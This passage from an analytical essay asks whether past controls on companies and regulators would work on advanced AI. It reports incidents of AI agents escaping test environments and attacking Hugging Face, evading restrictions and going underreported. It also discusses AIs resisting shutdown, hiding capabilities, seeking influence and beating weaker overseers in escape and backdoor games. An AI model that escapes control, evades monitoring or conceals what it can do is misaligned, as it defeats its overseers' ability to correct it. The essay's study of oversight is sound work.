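Those 85 years support the precedent in one respect, because an organization with a huge army submitted to a legislature thousands of miles away. The company needed British loans, a renewed charter and the protection of the Royal Navy, and its officers generally hoped to retire with their fortunes to Britain, where the courts could punish them. Parliament was less effective at punishing individuals. The House of Lords tried Hastings for misconduct from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him. Many members of Parliament also owned shares in the company, which gave them a reason to be lenient with it.

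An organization can need people's labour without needing their consent. The East India Company conquered much of India with Indian soldiers because it could pay them. An AI with money might likewise hire people to do what it could not do itself, even if most people opposed it.

### Human writing as a source of human aims

A language model learns from human writing, so it picks up human ideas about promises, fairness and cruelty. These ideas could partly replace the shared aims of human staff, and they make an AI with entirely alien goals somewhat less likely. But the same writing also describes how to defraud and manipulate people, and a model can understand a value without acting on it.

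Later training can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humanity. GPT-4o is now old, but the experiment shows that a developer can damage a model's good behaviour without intending to.

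The writing that AI learns from is also changing. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles entered the training data of later models, some of which readily imitated Sydney. As AI produces more of its own training data, human writing will probably become a weaker guarantee that AI will share human aims.

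### A trained duty to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a substitute for employees who refuse unlawful orders: the law should require AI agents, at least in high-stakes work such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when their principals demand them. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman". It does not fear prison, and it breaks the law whenever the benefit to its principal exceeds the expected penalty.

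In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. If the state were immune from suit, the prisoner might get nothing.

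The larger worry is a leader who wants to become a dictator. Today he needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. If obedient AIs replaced them, he would no longer need people who might refuse. Law-following AIs would restore this obstacle, and they might refuse more reliably than the policemen at Józefów did.

Punishing AIs directly is a poor alternative. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including confiscating an AI's assets, modifying it and destroying it, and finds them hard to design. An AI that saw the law itself as a reason to obey would comply without sanctions, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. But existing law may leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that acts which are harmless when a person does them may be harmful when AIs do them at superhuman speed or scale. Many crimes also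 depend on intent, which is hard to establish in an AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some immoral acts are legal, so a law-following AI would not always behave well. A dictator who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and the AIs might then obey him. An AI that judges its orders for itself could also refuse a lawful one by mistake, so its overseers would need a safe way to overrule it. Allowing the AI to decline a task, but never to resist being shut down or retrained, would limit the damage from such mistakes.

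An AI's trained duty to refuse lasts only as long as the people who control the AI want to keep it. A ruler who wants an army that won't refuse his orders has to replace thousands of officers, which others will notice, but with AI he may need to retrain only one model. Training is also still unreliable. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law in 2025, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next year.

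### Power stations and chip factories

An AI also depends on people physically. It runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. An AI that lost the cooperation of the people in these industries could not keep running for many years, whatever its aims. This dependence protects people regardless of how the AI was trained, and the AI cannot remove it by argument.

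It is a blunt form of control, though. A power worker who cuts off a data centre may also cut off a hospital, and the AI may have copies elsewhere. The workers would have to know that something was wrong and act together, and their employers would lose money if they did. The AI could also pay people to keep working, as the East India Company paid its soldiers.

For now, AI's dependence on people looks more durable than the aims a model learned from human writing or its trained duty to refuse, because building factories takes longer than retraining a model. This dependence would weaken as robots took over construction, mining and repairs. Nobody knows how long that will take, and an AI that wanted to be free of people would have reason to speed it up.

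## Reform after visible failures

Many of the controls people have over organizations came only after serious failures. Parliament largely left the East India Company alone until it ran out of money, and Congress created a body to inspect auditors only after Enron collapsed. Late controls may still be good enough if institutions learn from their failures. American drug law and bank regulation both grew out of disasters, but one has lasted much better than the other.

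### Poisoned medicine

In the early 1930s, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Most of those involved knew that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was obsolete, but they disagreed bitterly about what should replace it (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exhibited harmful products that were legal, and a reporter called the display "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA, the bill to replace the Act still spent five years in Congress.

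In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical closely related to antifreeze, and had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining medicine, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. Fewer than six gallons had caused all the deaths. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself an offence, so the FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which meant that it should contain alcohol, and it contained none.

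The deaths prompted Congress to act on the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. It required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, this changed the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

That power later helped the United States avoid most of the harm from thalidomide, a much larger disaster. Companies in West Germany and elsewhere sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug did not go on sale there, although doctors handed out trial supplies and about 17 American children had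 birth defects as a result.

The thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962, and Congress tightened the law that October. Until then, an application to sell a new drug had taken effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. The new law required companies to wait for approval, follow stricter rules when testing drugs on people, and prove that their drugs worked. The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning for tougher drug laws for years, and the scandal won him the votes.

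Drug law has loosened somewhat since. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules kept useful medicines off the market, and in the late 1980s people with AIDS protested that they were dying while the FDA deliberated. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved within a decade. An agency partly funded by the industry it regulates may become more lenient. But companies must still prove a drug is safe before selling it, almost ninety years after the deaths that led to the rule.

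### The bank just below the threshold

Banking law weakened much faster. In 2008 falling house prices left American banks with huge losses on mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the government rescued others with public money. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether they could survive another severe recession. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked for a higher threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised the main one to $250 billion.

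His bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into very safe long-term bonds that paid little interest. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, is worth about 24% less once new bonds pay 4.5%. On 9 March 2023 frightened customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

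The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, published a critical review of its own work seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also found that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become, and had done too little about the problems they noticed. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve also blamed the 2018 law and the less assertive supervision that accompanied it.

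American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes the charge against the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's view that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. The stress tests might not have helped much either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 was a deep recession like that of 2008, with interest rates near zero, in which Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have gained value.

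### Why prevention wins few votes

A politician who had kept the stricter rules in 2018 could hardly have campaigned on preventing a bank failure, since voters would never have seen one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this problem in how Americans vote after natural disasters. They compared each county's presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness.

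The president's party did better where relief spending had risen, and a doubling of that spending was associated with a gain of roughly 0.3 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness spending greatly reduced damage, however. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra $6.7 million of it prevented about $49.4 million of damage within one election cycle, or more than $7 for every dollar. Counting the benefits in later years raised this to about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The $15 is an average for the projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might do less good, but even a third of that return would justify spending more.

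Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters respond this way. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular household, while a flood wall protects everyone a little. The benefits of the wall may also come too late for the politician who funded it. If a serious flood has a 4% chance each year, the chance of none during a president's four-year term is about 85% (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85). When a flood does come and the wall holds, people cannot see the damage it prevented.

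Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. But people can sincerely support flood walls when asked and still vote based on the relief cheque they remember.

Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress passes too few laws to prevent future harms because of its procedures, the incentives of legislators and companies, and the growing complexity of many industries. They add that the laws it does pass tend to become less effective over time.

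### Laws made in a hurry

If legislators mostly act after a crisis, much depends on how well they legislate then. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that they do it badly. She examined four requirements Congress imposed on companies after Enron's collapse, including independent audit committees and a ban on company loans to executives. Research available at the time suggested that these would do little for investors, but legislators ignored it or did not know about it. The Senate adopted the loan ban without debate.

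Romano also found that supporters of several of the ideas had promoted them for years before presenting them as remedies for Enron, although the ideas had little or nothing to do with its failure. Business groups and accountants would normally have pointed out the flaws, but the scandal had left them too weak to resist.

The law professor John Coffee replied that waiting for a calmer time usually means having no law. Suppose a rule would save each of 100 million households $10 and cost each of ten banks $50 million. The households would gain $1 billion and the banks would lose half that. But nobody lobbies Congress over $10, while each bank could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argued that only a major crisis gives politicians enough reason to organize the scattered majority. Once the crisis passes, the organized minority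 regains its influence, and lax enforcement and later amendments weaken the law. He called this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but says that legislators and regulators usually correct them quickly. In a later essay, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he wrote that Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that the new $250 billion threshold might be too high. He also noted that regulators never adopted the limits on bankers' incentive pay that the Act called for.

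Coffee traces his cycle to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, which is a poor example. Parliament passed the Bubble Act that June, months before South Sea shares collapsed, and the company supported the Act because it would hold back competitors. The cycle fits recent events better. In July 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks. The banks campaigned hard against them, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to cut the increase for the biggest banks by about half.

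Romano expects a different pattern. Her later essay, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes a one-way ratchet, in which each financial crisis adds costly rules that make regulation as a whole less effective. Drug law looks more like a ratchet than a cycle, though not obviously a harmful one. Coffee's account of Dodd-Frank may explain why drug law differs from financial regulation. He thinks the public never understood the rules on bank risk and nearly everyone likes easy credit. In the case of drugs, anyone can understand why a company should not be allowed to poison children, and few voters would gain from allowing it.

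The criticism that crisis laws are badly made is fair for the four Sarbanes-Oxley requirements Romano studied, but she did not assess the board the Act created to inspect auditors, which seems to have improved their work. Old proposals adopted after a crisis can also be good ones. Before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, Kefauver already planned to require proof that a drug works, and that requirement is still law. The contents of a crisis law depend heavily on which proposals were ready before the crisis.

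### What it takes to learn from a failure

In these histories, a failure led to better control only when five conditions were met. People saw the harm, and they survived it well enough to respond. Someone traced it to its cause, which took twenty years with the Post Office's Horizon software. The next danger was similar enough for the new rule to help, as it was with thalidomide but not with Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. And the rule was in force before that danger arrived. Even if each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, all five will be met only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

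Other countries may also fail to learn from one country's disaster. Medicines containing diethylene glycol killed dozens of children in Haiti in 1996 and dozens more in the Gambia in 2022, long after American chemists had identified the poison.

Survival is the only one of the five where nobody can make up for a failure later. Ashby illustrated this by noting that someone who wins with one of three lottery tickets has done well, while someone tried for murder three times needs all three acquittals. A regulator that faces fatal disturbances likewise has to succeed every time.

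A regulator that would be destroyed by its first failure has to meet a very high standard. If it deals correctly with 99% of disturbances, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To have a 95% chance, it could fail only about once in 2,000 disturbances. The FDA improved by learning from its failures, which such a regulator could not do.

Overseers can still learn from small failures if they have the same causes as large ones. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, so that airlines can fix a problem before it causes a crash.

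### The attack on Hugging Face and the response

AI developers had a near miss of their own in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported little damage to its customers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in an account published in August. The company promised better isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring.

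OpenAI also paused some of its training that month, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work. On 10 September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI. A day later, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Democrats were also demanding information. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers too, though its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack.

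On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, another agent got around its restrictions during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. OpenAI then paused more of its work on its most capable models. The White House accord that followed at the end of the month is nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

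California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

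California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits it gained unlawfully. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would together pay $400,000, which would hardly deter them, though the court could count many more violations.

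Two days after the lawsuit, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that in tests its investigators had got past the safeguards of four popular AI systems and obtained help with planning attacks from each in less than 12 hours. The office ran too few tests to compare the systems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and much of the information was already online. But tests like these can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans early hearings on AI. Congress had still not passed a law in response to the July attack.

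### A warning that worked, or a failure small enough to survive

Hugging Face survived the attack easily, and the public learned of it quickly because Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and had strong reasons to announce it. But if California's figures are right, the public had not heard about most of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents.

Investigators have traced the cause only in part. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. California's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both explanations may be right, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have. But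 a court order against one company would not be enough if the whole industry has the problem.

OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent the escape on 20 September, although they may have helped the company notice it. Congress has been slow, but not unusually so. The 1938 Act came about eight months after the first deaths from the elixir, and Dodd-Frank came 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. On the 1938 Act's timetable, a law on AI would arrive in about March 2027. Romano, drawing on earlier political science, says that a shift in public mood, new elected officials and a dramatic event create an opportunity for a new law. The dramatic event has happened, and the new officials take office in January.

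The hardest question is whether the next failure will resemble this one. Investigators at Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. An AI that did its damage quietly, or left no such record, might get past every safeguard that developers built in response to the July failure.

The attack arguably worked as a warning. It did little damage, developers interrupted valuable work, and within about four months a state had taken the largest of them to court. But the pauses and the accord were voluntary, the lawsuit may fail, and none of this would have helped if the first serious failure had been fatal. The episode is evidence that warnings can work for failures of this size, but it provides little evidence about larger ones, because people can only have learned from the failures they survived.

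Demanding evidence of safety in advance, as drug law does, is a way to rely less on surviving failures. But a rule that required this evidence only as a condition of release, like the 1938 rule, would have missed the July attack, which happened during testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The stricter 1962 rules on testing drugs on people are a closer precedent, since they apply while a company is still learning what its product does.

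## When the agent is more capable than its principal

Frances Kelsey could see what was missing from the thalidomide application because she had much the same training as the people who wrote it. Someone overseeing a highly capable AI may not have that advantage. The fourth premise of the precedent argument is that the mechanisms people use to oversee companies and agencies would still work on such an AI. In 2019, Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated whether the economics of principals and agents supports this premise.

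### Hanson's young monarch

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a queen, who needs agents to manage her kingdom. A more capable treasurer could cheat her more cleverly but could also run her finances better. Hanson sees no clear reason to think more capable ministers would leave her worse off on average, and he suspects she would be better off.

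Hanson thinks it plausible that a kingdom's yield and the amount its ministers waste or keep both grow roughly in step as the ministers become more able. Suppose the kingdom yields 100 and the ministers waste or keep 8, leaving the queen 92. If abler ministers raise the yield to 200 and waste or keep 16, she gets 184. She would be worse off only if they wasted or kept more than 108, and Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature that predicts so large an increase.

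He was answering Christiano, who expected machine learning to help people far more with goals that are easy to measure than with other goals. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Companies would eventually raise their profits by manipulating customers, and automated policing would reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Some systems might also start seeking influence and pass whatever tests people set them, until many of them failed at once and people could not regain control. Christiano thought catastrophe would probably start in these ways rather than with a malicious AI suddenly seizing power.

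### Losses that come after the job

Hanson read this as a prediction that AIs would earn ruinous agency rents. Christiano replied that he expected rents of an ordinary size. He thought the main loss would come later, from what AIs did with the influence they had gained. A gardener who slightly overcharges his employer earns an agency rent. If he then saves the money, buys a gun and robs her, she loses far more, but the theory of agency rents does not cover the robbery.

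Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AIs own 1%. People's wealth grows by 3% a year, while the AIs' wealth grows by 10% because the AIs reinvest nearly everything. After about 70 years each side owns half, and after another 33 years the AIs own 90%. People keep getting richer, and are nearly eight times as rich as they started by the time the AIs own half. Christiano still counts this as a loss, because people also care about their share of influence over the future, and AIs with most of the wealth might stop respecting property rights. Hanson is less troubled, and has compared people in such a world to pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who mainly need the locals to obey the law.

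Christiano also changed the story of the young monarch. He argued that she is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because to keep up she has to leave her own advisers more and more decisions that she understands less and less. Hanson asked for a model that showed this effect.

### What the economic models leave out

Christiano's more basic objection was that the standard models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. Hanson replied that models with a less rational principal exist and show no huge increase in rents. A reader then searched the five reviews Hanson had cited and could not find such a model.

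Carlier and Davidson searched more widely in 2020 and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson is right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, but they have hardly studied the question. A model in which everyone reasons perfectly cannot show what happens when one side reasons better.

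Carlier and Davidson found that most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and that courts enforce contracts. They thought the second assumption might still hold, because people who could not enforce contracts against AIs would soon notice and stop using the AIs. One reader doubted that people would notice soon. People might also find out only after they had come to depend on the AIs.

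Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that any theory can be criticised for leaving something out, and that economists would have had good reason to model principals' ignorance of possible actions if it mattered much in ordinary life. He thought that those who believe it matters for AI should build the models themselves. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* also defends the existing theory, arguing that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers now call scheming.

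How much the missing features matter depends on the kind of capability gap. An AI may know more than its overseers, act faster, take actions they never thought of, or outwit them.

### A gap in knowledge

Hanson's case is strongest when the agent's only advantage is knowing more. A legislature that knows a job will cost one of two amounts can offer the higher amount and overpay by at most the difference.

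The principal is in a weaker position if she hasn't thought of all the possible costs. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) examines when a supplier would tell her about the ones she has missed. Suppose a government believes that a radar system will cost a contractor either £80 million or £100 million. If the cost could also be £120 million, a contractor facing that cost will say so, because otherwise the government will offer too little. Contractors with lower costs will also want to mention it, since it makes their own costs look low by comparison.

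If the cost could instead be as low as £50 million, no contractor will mention that possibility. A contractor whose cost is £50 million can keep quiet and accept £80 million or more, and the others would only make themselves look expensive by mentioning it. With more than three possible costs, some contractors may also keep quiet about the higher ones.

Suspicion helps less here than it did with Grossman's boxes of apples. His buyer could infer the worst from a missing label because she knew what information a label might have contained. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work showing that this inference fails when the buyer does not know that a particular quality exists, because she cannot notice that the seller has not mentioned it.

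The government still gets its radar at a price it thought worth paying, so the loss is limited. Ignorance can also do harm when nobody is cheating. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that an agent with exactly the same aims as its principal may still act against her wishes if one of them lacks information. LaCroix expects such gaps to widen as AI systems become more general and serve more people. The argument is plausible, but it is conceptual and not backed by measurements.

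### A gap in speed

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the three usual remedies for agency problems, all weaken when the agent is an AI. Pay and penalties work only on an agent that cares about them, and giving an AI its own financial interest could create the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. Many of its failures may also come from incompetence, which bonuses do not fix. A capable AI might also resist dismissal.

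An AI's speed mainly affects how well people can monitor it. Suppose an AI takes ten actions a second during an eight-hour day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. She can check 960 of its 288,000 actions, or one in 300. If the AI runs as a thousand copies, she can check one in 300,000. Other AIs could monitor it fast enough, but Kolt warns that they can have the same faults as the AI they watch, and that people may trust the arrangement too much.

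Kolt also points out that AI agents can be easier to observe than people, partly because they can record everything they do. With a complete record, the reviewer can use her 960 checks on the actions that matter most.

An overseer can also make the AI wait. A bank could let an AI pay small bills at once but hold any payment above £10,000 until a person approves it. The gap in speed is therefore the easiest of the four to close, though the delay costs money and a rival bank may choose not to impose one. A delay also doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell a good payment from a bad one.

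### Actions the principal has not foreseen

Suppose a principal gets 10 if her agent works, 2 if it shirks and nothing if she has no agent. She delegates, because even the worst outcome she can imagine is better than having no agent. But the agent has a third option, which benefits it and leaves her with a loss of 100. She has never thought of this option, so she still delegates, and the agent takes it.

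In the standard models, delegation never leaves the principal worse off on average, because she would have refused any arrangement that did. That guarantee holds only if she knows every action the agent might take.

A more cautious principal may suspect that she has missed something. If the agent would otherwise work, she should delegate only if she thinks the chance of the disaster is below about 9% (10 ÷ 110). If it would otherwise shirk, the limit is about 2% (2 ÷ 102). But she has little basis for estimating the chance of an action she cannot describe. Carlier and Davidson doubted for similar reasons that we could learn much about such accidents from agency models. They found one model in which an employer does not know that his employee can improve short-term results by making later ones worse. The employee does so, but that result was already built into the assumptions. Hanson replied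 that supply and demand is an equally simple model and still useful.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of an action that nobody would have thought to forbid. People ask an AI to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it develops a catalyst that does so very quickly, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Economists have since studied agents who know about options that their principals do not. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) finds that an agent may gain by hiding some of these options. For example, a financial adviser might describe only the safest and the riskiest investments. His client then has more to lose by forbidding the risky ones, because she doesn't know about the moderate ones she would have preferred. Francetich and Schipper also cite a model in which,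 worryingly, principals who are aware of fewer possibilities give their agents more freedom.

The client can do better if she lets the adviser come back later with a new proposal. Auster and Pavoni found that she will accept many such proposals because she can infer only roughly what lies behind them, and that both she and the adviser gain.

Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, asks what it would take to get an expert to reveal everything. An investor does not know that exchange rates affect her returns, and her broker, who prefers investments that pay him more commission, does. Their average payoffs are:

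| | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| The broker says nothing | 3 | 2 |
| He explains, and she then chooses freely | 5 | 1 |
| He explains, and can veto any change to her original choice | 4 | 3 |

(Piermont gives a different contract for the last case, but this is the best one under the paper's own payoffs.) The broker does better by keeping quiet if there is no veto, but with the veto he explains, and both of them gain. The investor gets 4, rather than the 5 she would have got if she had already known what he explains. An expert with several things to reveal will generally reveal them slowly, since each new agreement becomes the least he can end up with.

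Piermont proves that no weaker promise will reliably get the expert to reveal everything, and doubts that a politician could credibly promise a scientific adviser such a veto. Making that promise to an AI would be even harder. If the AI revealed that it could switch off its monitoring, its overseers would want to take that ability away, even if this left the AI worse off by its own standards. They would therefore have to choose between learning what the AI can do and keeping the power to correct it. They also could not easily catch it holding back, because in Piermont's model an expert can always pretend to know less than he does.

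Several agents together may reveal what one would hide. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), Pram and Schipper propose that a mediator collect each agent's report, tell all the agents about any new possibilities, and let them revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. This might work well with human contractors who have different experience, but it would work less well with AIs that had learned from the same data or all preferred to hide the same option.

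These models fill part of the gap that Carlier and Davidson found, and the losses in them are fairly modest, as Hanson would expect. But the agents in these models do just what they have agreed to do, so the principal loses only part of the gain through her ignorance. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face without asking for anyone's agreement.

### A gap in strategic skill

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined a child in a worse position than Hanson's monarch. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it and look after her. She has no trusted adult to advise her and cannot check anyone's references, so she has to rely on interviews and trial tasks she makes up herself. Some applicants sincerely want to help her, some will do whatever pleases her at the time, and some want the money, but all of them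 can work out what she hopes to hear.

Hanson asked whether more capable ministers are better on average. Cotra asks whether the child in her story can tell which ones are honest. That is harder when they are more capable, because a capable fraud passes more tests. But the story leaves out the courts, relatives and trustees who protect real heirs. The dispute is over whether anything similar would protect people from an AI, so the story cannot settle it.

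In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong answered Hanson with historical examples of rulers who lost power. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered soon afterwards. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. The Guangxu Emperor of China spent his last years under house arrest on the orders of the Empress Dowager Cixi. Armstrong concluded that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and that economists find modest losses because they study places with strong institutions.

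A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the disasters and should have checked whether child rulers fall more often than adult ones. Guangxu was also a poor example, because he was 27 when Cixi confined him in 1898, and she had put him on the throne, so he had never chosen her as his agent.

The English record is less bleak than Armstrong's list. Of the six boys who became king between the Norman Conquest and 1547, only Edward V was deposed as a boy. Richard II and Henry VI lost their thrones as adults. When Henry III became king at nine in 1216, rebel barons and a French prince held much of the country. His regent, William Marshal, defeated them and kept the throne for him. The historian Emily Joan Ward, who studied boy kings in England, Scotland, France and Germany, argued in 2022 against the old assumption that a child on the throne meant disorder.

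These boys had two protections that people overseeing an AI might lack. First, other barons and the pope's representative, who were presumably about as shrewd as Marshal, could see what he was doing. Second, the boys grew up, so a minister had to expect an adult master within a few years. Roger Mortimer ruled England with Edward III's mother until 1330, when Edward, then 17, had him seized and executed. An AI's overseers may instead fall further behind it every year.

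Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century and found that states did worse under less able rulers, so ministers evidently did not make up for a king's lack of ability. But a ruler's ability made no difference where a parliament limited his power. This fits Armstrong's view that institutions matter a great deal, although parliaments may have helped mainly by limiting the harm the king himself could do.

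### How often a weaker overseer wins

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured a gap in strategic skill directly by having language models play games against each other. One model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system chess players use, in which a player 400 points behind an opponent wins about one game in eleven:

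1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%

They gave each model one score for general ability and separate scores for its skill in each role. They then estimated how often overseers would succeed against an AI 400 points above them in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
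| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The success rate in debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, and the estimates use the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

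Engels and colleagues found that which side gained more from greater ability depended on the game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more likely to fool them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because more of the attackers' sabotaged programs worked. More capable attackers were no better at hiding the flaws that worked. The design of the task can therefore matter as much as the gap in ability between the agent and its overseer.

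The games are a poor guide to how often people would lose control of a real AI. The researchers told the models to act as opponents, so the results don't show how often an AI would choose to. In the wargame, a third AI decided whether the escape had succeeded, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The researchers measured general ability using a public ranking of chatbots based on users' preferences, which may reward pleasing answers as well as intelligence. The models are also old now. Most importantly for the precedent argument, no overseer had auditors, whistleblowers or courts to help it, so the low success rates don't show how well an institution would do.

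Engels and colleagues also tested a game in which extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who goes first can guarantee a win by saying 1 and then always bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, however capable the opponent is.

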